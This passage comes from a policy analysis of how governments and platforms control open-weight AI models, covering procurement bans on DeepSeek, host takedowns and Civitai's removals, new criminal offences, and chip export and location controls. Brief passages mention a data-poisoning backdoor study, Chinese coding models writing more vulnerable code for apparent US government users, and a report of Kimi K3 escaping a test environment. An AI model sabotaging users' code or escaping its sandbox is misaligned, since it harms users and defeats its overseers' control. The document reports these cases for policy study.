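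The department makes some allowance for this, for example by requiring the integrator to describe the training data only "where reasonably knowable". Vought likewise acknowledges that what an intermediary can tell an agency depends on whether the original developer cooperates. The integrator can test how the base model behaves but may never learn why it behaves that way, so it has a reason to choose a well-documented model or one whose developer will answer questions.

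A public agency in the European Union that bought a tool built on an open-weight model would often also depend on its integrator, because the AI Act's duty to inform companies that build on a model doesn't cover open-source models without systemic risk.

The conditions also may not apply when there is no seller. OMB doesn't require agencies to apply them to a model acquired under a free, open-source licence, though it tells agencies to check the model before use. An agency that downloads the weights itself could therefore lack a warranty that an integrator might provide for the same weights.

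The integrator may meet the neutrality condition without changing the weights, by adding a standing instruction or a filter. Either would affect only the copy it delivers, but the change should last in that copy because the integrator has to maintain it for the length of the contract. Other people can remove the refusals from any other copy without affecting the department's tool.

Testing can miss problems even when the seller cooperates. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a June 2026 study by the contractor Booz Allen, in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. An agency could miss this if its testers didn't say whom they worked for. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, would be even harder to find. Research by Anthropic and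 AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant one, although there is no public evidence that any state has done this to a Chinese model.

### Excluding a developer altogether

A buyer that doesn't trust its own tests can refuse a developer's products regardless of how they behave. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states then barred it from government devices. In December 2025, the annual defence law required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, Lawfare reported.

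The Department of Homeland Security went further in July 2026, ordering civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. It didn't make the order public until October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, so an integrator can't avoid the ban by fine-tuning a DeepSeek model and selling it under another name.

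Many contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used DeepSeek, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. They have three business days to report anything they find, and they may not use DeepSeek on civilian contracts in future.

Much of the official reasoning concerns DeepSeek's own app and servers, which can send users' data to China. A copy of the weights running on an American company's machines does not send prompts to DeepSeek. But the department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026).

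There is also evidence that some unwanted traits are in the weights. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, even when CAISI ran downloaded copies in English. This finding is a better reason to exclude products built on the weights, but it may apply equally to other Chinese models. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order names no other Chinese developer, so a contractor could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi.

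### Private use of Chinese models

The bans don't apply to companies' ordinary private business, and use of Chinese models grew quickly while the early bans were in force. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. By April 2026, Chinese developers accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens there. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) gives almost the same early figures, 1% and 30%, for "global AI workloads". Those figures may come from the same data, in which case they cover only OpenRouter.

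DeepSeek was the most used model on OpenRouter in August 2026, with a 27% share, according to KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier*. Private use grew despite the bans on government devices, although it might have grown faster without them. It is too early to judge the civilian order, which the public learned about only in October.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China led a seven-month investigation into why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models, and published a report on 20 November 2026. They also considered whether American developers offer a good enough alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

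According to Uren (2026), the committees cite OpenRouter data showing that 60% of token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. They warn that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can run open weights on their own machines. But OpenRouter also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true open-weight share could be lower than 60%.

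The investigation focused on three companies. Airbnb built a customer service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash told the committees it had deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

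All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. DoorDash also said it takes precautions, such as treating the model's outputs as untrusted and checking that nobody has altered the model files. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks vague and thinks any company should take such precautions with any model. These precautions protect against tampering and some bad outputs, but a company still needs to know which model it is running.

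Composer 2 shows how difficult that can be. According to Jones, Anysphere released the model before disclosing that it had built it on Kimi. If the government had already banned Kimi, a contractor using Composer 2 at its launch could have violated the ban without knowing. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, which would help if sellers filled it in honestly. Someone who modifies and renames a model but sells nothing would have no reason to provide one.

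The committees also want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. This could affect private companies much more than a ban on government devices would. A contractor's engineers might have to stop using Composer 2 to write software for an agency, even if the finished software contained no AI. A contractor that didn't want to run separate tools for government and private work might drop the model entirely.

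Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This suggests that political pressure can affect which models companies use before a ban exists. But SpaceX bought Cursor in August and has its own Grok models, so Anysphere also had a commercial reason to switch.

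### Creating an American alternative

Exclusion leaves buyers with fewer models, so some proposals would help American developers release better ones. The committees recommend a national programme that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would buy the resulting models, creating "anchor demand" that gives developers some dependable income. Uren supports the idea because American open-weight models are not as good as the Chinese ones. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to letting other developers train on their models' output.

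The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress was advancing in September 2026, would take a lighter approach by promoting the use of American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The three companies in the investigation chose Chinese models largely for price and performance, which warnings don't change, though publicity might persuade a cautious company.

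The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes that Congress shield the leading American laboratories from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

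The schedule matters because companies can't easily plan products around occasional releases. The institute considers the schedule and price major reasons developers choose Chinese models. Once the weights are public, many hosting companies can compete to run them, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing.

This trade could influence models before publication. If people who modify models usually started from American ones instead of Qwen, any durable trait in those models would also reach many derivatives. CAISI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model CAISI tested, so open-weight models needn't have weak security. The independent evaluators would still need to test each model with its refusals removed.

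The institute admits that there may be few suitable models. They would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and unlikely to reveal the laboratories' most valuable work. A laboratory would have an incentive to release the weakest model that still counted as "capable", and one that didn't need the antitrust protection could ignore the offer.

### Whether public demand sets market standards

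Supporters of procurement rules often hope that a seller will build one product to the government's standard and sell it to everyone. Whether the seller does so depends on how much of its revenue comes from the government and how much a separate version would cost.

Suppose a seller gets 5% of its revenue from the government, earns the same margin on all sales and can offer only one version. Meeting the government's condition is profitable only if it drives away less than 5 ÷ 95, or about 5.3%, of private sales. A small public share can therefore be enough if most private customers don't mind the condition. But a seller that can satisfy the government with a standing instruction doesn't need to change what other customers get, so the neutrality rules are unlikely to spread far this way.

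A condition on pretraining would be more likely to affect what other customers receive, because training a second large model is expensive. If an agency required a model trained without certain biology data, a developer that accepted might sell the same model to everyone. An integrator couldn't meet that condition by modifying an ordinary model. It would need an open-weight model whose developer had already filtered the training data, and if none existed, the agency would receive no bids.

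Federal money might still matter more for open-weight models than their popularity suggests, because they earn so little per token. Take the OpenRouter figure of 60% and suppose that closed models cost 30 times as much throughout. Open models would then receive

60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 4.8%

of the spending. The price gap is usually smaller, so their real share of spending is probably higher. Even so, a modest federal budget could be a large part of the income of an American company that sells services around open models. It would mean much less to a developer with a large closed business.

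Huawei's history gives reason to doubt that official disapproval is enough to stop companies from buying a product. As the House Homeland Security Committee recounts, a congressional committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to put cost before security again. A government that wanted to pay to replace AI models would also struggle to find all the copies.

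Integrators that depend on federal contracts are the easiest companies to influence through procurement rules. They are responsible for a model they didn't train, and they have to report a banned component in their supply chain and replace it if the rules change. A releaser that gives its weights away and doesn't want federal business can ignore these conditions, as can an anonymous modifier.

Purchasing rules also don't restrain criminals, who don't need to sell anything to governments. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. By then, governments had been banning DeepSeek from their own devices for more than a year.

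## Model hosts and individual users as legal targets

The attacker in South Korea had no government contract that could be withdrawn. When a model's releaser and modifiers are also out of reach, the law can still target the host that distributes the model and the people who use it. Most hosts are companies with offices, staff and income. Users are harder to find, but the threat of prosecution can deter even those who couldn't pay damages.

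### How a takedown works

A takedown usually begins when someone notifies the host that a file breaks the law or the host's own rules. The host identifies the file, decides whether the complaint is justified, and, if so, removes the file or restricts access to it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub (a code-sharing site), and Civitai (a site for sharing image models) handled such cases.

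Moderators find a model harder to judge than a photograph, because they can't tell what it does by looking at the file, and the same model can be used for good or bad purposes. In 2022, a YouTuber fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if the YouTuber added warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Staff eventually blocked all access, saying they couldn't find a licence or access rule that would limit the model to research.

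Someone also has to discover a file before they can send a notice about it. Civitai let users offer "bounties", rewards for making a requested model or image, and some of the requests concerned real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a message on some of these pages that let the person depicted, or their lawyer, ask for the bounty's removal, but they could do so only if they knew the page existed.

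Once a host has identified a banned file, it can recognise exact copies automatically. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the hash of every new upload. A renamed copy still matches, but altering even one of the model's weights changes the hash, so the check misses modified copies. To identify those, the host has to rely on the model's description, tests of its output or another complaint.

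Copies of a model can remain online for years after a takedown. In 2019, the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and posted it on GitHub. GitHub removed those versions, but Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations there in the autumn of 2023.

Hosts can also remove things they should have kept, and governments could get them to withdraw satire as well as dangerous models. GitHub took down a popular tool for downloading YouTube videos after the American recording industry complained, then restored it on legal advice. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that made Xi Jinping appear to sing, citing a component's licence that banned political uses. The company later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether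 there had been official pressure.

### What the law requires of hosts

American law imposes few duties on hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from liability for most material their users post, even after somebody complains. Copyright is an important exception, because hosts are expected under a separate statute to remove infringing files when they receive a valid notice. Section 230 also doesn't protect hosts from federal criminal prosecution.

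The patient in the earlier example would therefore have a weak claim against a host that only stored the modified model. Her claim might be stronger if the host had also run it, because Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. Civitai, for instance, generates images for its users, and a court could decide that a service helps create what it produces on its own machines.

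Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host becomes liable for an illegal upload only if it has "actual knowledge or awareness" of it and fails to act quickly. A notice provides that knowledge if it lets a reasonably careful business recognise that the upload is illegal without a detailed legal or factual investigation.

This test works for a stolen film, but the evidence against a model may consist of laboratory results that a host's staff can't check. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" listing the tests and other information a complaint about a model should contain. These would make serious complaints easier to act on, but a person who has just discovered fake nudes of herself can't reasonably be expected to run the tests.

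The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face published no figure. NVIDIA says that more than 18 million people now use Hugging Face worldwide, so Hugging Face is probably below the threshold. A host below the threshold can still distribute a very dangerous file to a few thousand skilled people.

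Australia regulates model hosts more directly. *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), released by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, lists duties that can apply to a "model distribution platform". The host must have and enforce rules against child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, respond promptly to reports, and take steps to deter users from sharing such material. It must also require users to reduce the risk that a model will generate such material.

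Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make abuse images, some depicting real children. After eSafety raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms of service for all account holders worldwide. According to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*, uploaders must now take steps to prevent misuse of their models, and the company must act when it learns of a breach. But the new terms don't change any model's weights, and an uploader who breaks them risks little more than losing an account.

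### How payment companies changed Civitai

Commercial pressure led to the largest removal of open models on record. Civitai hosted many adapters, small files that people add to an image model to make it reproduce a particular style, object or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that Civitai had flagged 33,804 of them, about 15%, as imitating real people.

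Civitai banned sexual images of real people in 2023, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the rule covered the example images on a model's page and largely left out the model itself. An adapter that could produce pornography of an actress could stay online as long as its example images were not sexual.

Civitai earned money from memberships and from Buzz, a virtual currency that users spent on generating images, so it depended on card payments. In May 2025, its payment processor objected to some of the site's content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai responded by banning depictions of self-harm and several kinds of sexual content. The company also stopped users from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

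These concessions weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users that card payments would stop three days later, but the processor left a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

Civitai then banned all models and images based on real people, including innocuous ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with replacement payment companies, which wanted it in place that week. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but the payment companies set the deadline. Within days, these companies had closed a loophole that the site's rules had left open since 2023.

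Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it first let the original uploaders retrieve their files, and users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. They wrote software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches, and more than 5,000 reappeared there under names such as "LORA" and "Test model".

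Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name didn't turn up these copies, so the archivists built a separate website where users could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy. A journalist found the files this way, using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. If the copies were exact, Hugging Face could also have found them by comparing hashes. It didn't answer the journalist's questions, and its content policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people.

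The journalist found copies of about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. More may survive on people's own machines or on other sites. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image models adapted for harmful services, cites a public list of Civitai mirrors and a guide to finding models the site has deleted.

The pressure also reached at least one other site, Tensor.Art, which had let users import models from Civitai. 404 Media (2025) reported that in July 2025 Tensor.Art disabled the import feature and banned sexual content and content based on celebrities, citing requirements from credit card organisations.

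Payment pressure reaches further than most national laws because it works on any site that needs to sell something, wherever its owners live. It has no effect on volunteers who pay for a mirror themselves. It is also indiscriminate and hard to challenge. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire, and no court or regulator had to approve the payment companies' demands.

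### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the model host Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face had not yet changed owners in December 2026.

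Hugging Face, an American company, was already within the reach of American law, but Nvidia's purchase will give it an owner with far more money for moderation and far more to lose. Gorwa and Veale doubted that small hosts could afford to examine models properly; Nvidia can afford to. Nvidia also needs export licences for many of its chips, which would give American officials an informal way to press it to remove a model they disliked.

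However, Nvidia sells chips, so it has a commercial reason to resist such pressure, and it has warned that restrictions on open-source or Chinese models are a risk to its business. The heads of both companies signed a letter urging the government to support open models, according to Fortune (2026).

Nvidia has also promised to keep the site open to the whole industry. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* expects that promise to be the central issue when competition authorities review the deal. Their main concern will be whether Nvidia would favour its own hardware. But if they made openness a binding condition, Nvidia could cite it when another part of the same government asked it to remove a lawful but worrying model.

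### Offences of making, possessing and using a model

Criminal law can apply to what a person does with a model, regardless of who that person is or how much computation they used. The British offence that Williams and colleagues discussed when it was still in a bill is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so it can include a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

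Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the item was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for long. Other defences cover police work, the security services and the communications regulator. A host that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. The official text still marked these provisions as not yet in force in late August 2026.

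An ordinary image model would probably fall outside the offence even if criminals misused it, because its developer didn't make it to generate abuse images. The offence targets anyone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images, or who knowingly keeps or passes on the result. It applies to every copy, however often people rename or alter the file. Because possession is an offence, police who seize a computer can bring a charge for the tool itself without proving that its owner made any images. The same Act creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images, but that offence covers only making and supplying the tools.

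Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's amended AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, the bans cover placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A breach carries the Act's highest level of penalty (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

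The bans cover systems built for these purposes. They also apply to a provider if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, as the British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The developer of an open image model would have trouble denying that misuse was foreseeable after tens of thousands of people's likenesses had appeared on Civitai. It might argue instead that the bans refer to systems and it had published only a model. Under the AI Act, a system includes further components, such as an interface. A business that put the model into an app couldn't use that argument.

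The ban on use generally doesn't reach people who use AI for purely personal purposes, because the AI Act generally imposes no duties on them. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would usually be subject to national criminal law instead. The European bans restrain the companies that sell such tools more than the individuals who use them.

When people use models illegally at home, police tend to find them through what they share. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to create thousands of abuse images. They said he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which could see his messages and reported his account to the national clearinghouse for such material. If he had kept the images to himself, neither Instagram nor the model's developer would have had anything to report.

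### A ban enforced at hosts and clouds

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (August 2026) argues that hosts could make a much wider ban workable. He wants the government to review open models as well as closed ones and to outlaw any that fail. He argues that publishing a model would not make a ban pointless, because people who wanted the model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these.

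He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as other goods on the dark web. Some criminals would still get them, but he points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws.

Civitai's case supports part of this argument. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper makers of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while. People who could once pick a celebrity from a gallery now had to know about a private archive, find the right entry and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name, and many casual users would give up instead.

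But MacCarthy is wrong that people would have to use an American host or cloud company. In 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and someone soon put the weights on BitTorrent. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a marketplace built on peer-to-peer technology so that nobody could moderate it. Downloaders don't have to trust the strangers who supply a file, because they can check it for changes against a hash published by the original developer.

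Peer-to-peer copying works better for small files than for large ones. At 100 megabits per second, a 200-megabyte adapter downloads in 16 seconds, a 1.4-terabyte model in about 31 hours, and a 5.6-terabyte model in more than five days. Other people also have to keep the whole file available for as long as anyone wants a copy. Few people could run a model of that size without renting machines. A ban enforced at model hosts and cloud providers would therefore restrict the largest models more than the small ones that fit on a home computer.

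Foreign hosts are a bigger problem for the ban than BitTorrent because they are just as convenient as American ones. Alibaba runs a model host, ModelScope, in China. If Hugging Face had to delete a Chinese model, the developer could keep offering the same file on ModelScope, and a user in Ohio would need only a different web address. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real gap in enforcement and proposes to close it through cooperation, above all with China. He thinks the U.S. government would have more leverage if every model had to pass its reviews before entering the American market.

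An American ban on a model published by a Chinese company would mostly affect people who obey American law until the two governments agreed that the model was dangerous. Agreement is plausible for child abuse material, where the two countries' police already cooperate, and perhaps for a model that clearly helped people make biological weapons. It is less likely for a model with strong hacking capabilities that Chinese businesses also used to find flaws in their own software.

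A ban on using a model would still have some value if only law-abiding users obeyed it, because they can cause harm by accident. MacCarthy mentions a report that Kimi K3, like several closed models, escaped from a test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. If a model tends to do such things unprompted, the risk grows with the number of companies that run it. A ban that stopped American businesses from using it would therefore reduce that risk, even if every criminal kept a copy.

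With fake nudes, too, much of the harm comes from people who make little effort. A pupil who would use an app on a classmate's photograph may not be willing to install an image model, find an adapter and learn to run both. Each extra step prevents some abuse, so hosts and payment companies can reduce it a good deal even if the files never disappear.

A group planning an attack on a hospital or a bank needs only one copy of a model, can wait days to download it, and may already know how to remove its refusals. A takedown helps against such a group only if it comes before the model has spread, and a public warning can make matters worse by prompting people to save copies. Civitai's users were saving models of celebrities to their own machines as early as 2023, when the site first tightened its rules, because they expected it to delete them.

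## Compute controls and training spread across many owners

Running a downloaded model requires a computer, and training a large new one requires hundreds or thousands. Compute controls are rules about who may buy, hold or rent that hardware. They appeal to governments because they can take effect before a model exists and don't require officials to find the people who later modify it.

### Why governments start with chips

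*Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis of American policy on the blog yage.ai, contrasts model weights, which people can copy for almost nothing, with AI chips, which have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. Governments can't stop code at a border as they can goods, but large-scale training needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which officials can classify and track.

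Few companies make the chips that developers use to train AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect almost every large developer in the world.

Compute controls affect who can train the next model, how large it can be, and how many copies people can run at once. They don't change the knowledge or refusal behavior of a model that has already been released.

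### Export rules for chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the most advanced, and began considering them case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that this would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

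*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Alibaba had approval for 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

Those 75,000 chips could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the speed assumed earlier for a high-end GPU. No Chinese model that ChinaTalk considered in October had used that much. A single licensing decision could therefore have given the developer of the most widely modified open models enough hardware for a record Chinese training run.

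A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also deleted the unused export-control entry for model weights.

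Congress may go further. In early December, lawmakers cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence law, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Lau and colleagues say an updated version would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Neither chamber had passed the final defence bill.

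### Checking where a chip is

A licence restricts where a chip may go, but a buyer can move it afterwards. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

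A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The system also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

Such a check relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Singapore.

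A smuggler could defeat the check by leaving one chip in Singapore to respond for a hundred others. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, make this harder because they can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and correctly configured. TecnoAndroid doesn't attribute this ability to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted estimated a few hundred miles for early prototypes. Either level of accuracy would usually distinguish Malaysia from China, but neither could reliably show that a chip had moved from Singapore to the data centres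 just across the strait in Malaysia.

Tang and Tran see the checks mainly as a way to decide where to investigate. There are too many chips to inspect in person, so it helps to know which ones have stopped reporting or appeared in an unexpected country.

In December 2026 the location checks were still Nvidia's own policy, and the company hadn't said when they would begin. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills cleared for the defence law, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is harder to defend now that Nvidia has decided to require tracking itself.

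Even perfect tracking of a chip would not show who is using it, which is the most important fact for AI policy. A company in Beijing can remotely train a model on chips that stay in Kuala Lumpur.

### Who is renting the chips

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs that might help with cyberattacks. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reporting.

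Renting became the easiest way around the chip export rules. The department had advised that the rules didn't cover cloud computing, so Chinese firms that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The allegation that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand concerns this kind of access.

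BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule of 19 November aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

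The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power, added up across the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, calls the limit notably low because the abandoned rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence.

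But 750 chips can still train a capable model. At the speed used above, they perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. In about four months, a Chinese company with sole use of them could match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. It would need more than two years to match the training compute of the largest Chinese models, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore slows the leading Chinese developers much more than it slows a smaller developer trying to reproduce the best open model of 2024.

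The rule also brings back some customer identification. Suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The rule covers customers who rent through an intermediary. It also applies if the customers change years after the chips arrived, in which case the data centre itself needs permission. Sites that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

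These checks concern who owns the customer. A data centre doesn't have to find out what its customers are training or whether the model will have safeguards, so a French or American group could rent the same 750 chips to build a model for criminals without triggering this rule. The rule also doesn't stop people from running Chinese models. An Indonesian company that serves Kimi K3 to Indonesian customers isn't providing computing power to Moonshot, although a data centre that ran Moonshot's own API would be.

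Lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department has the power to impose all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cloud services, and WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed new authority. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. BIS claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting, but Morrison Foerster considers that open to challenge in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

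A company that had built a data centre relying on the earlier advice would have good reason to sue. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the rule a basis in statute, and the remote access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act might do so.

Data centres inside the United States are another gap. The November rule applies to chips sent abroad, so it doesn't clearly reach a Chinese customer who rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case. A narrower bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but wouldn't require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

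### What hardware reveals about training, fine-tuning and use

Regulators can usually find a frontier pretraining run because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the few companies that can afford one are well known. A government that controls the chip supply can influence such a run before it starts.

Fine-tuning generally uses too little compute to be noticed. The company in the earlier example fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in about 29 hours on a single GPU. A data centre renting out that GPU would have no reason to examine the job closely.

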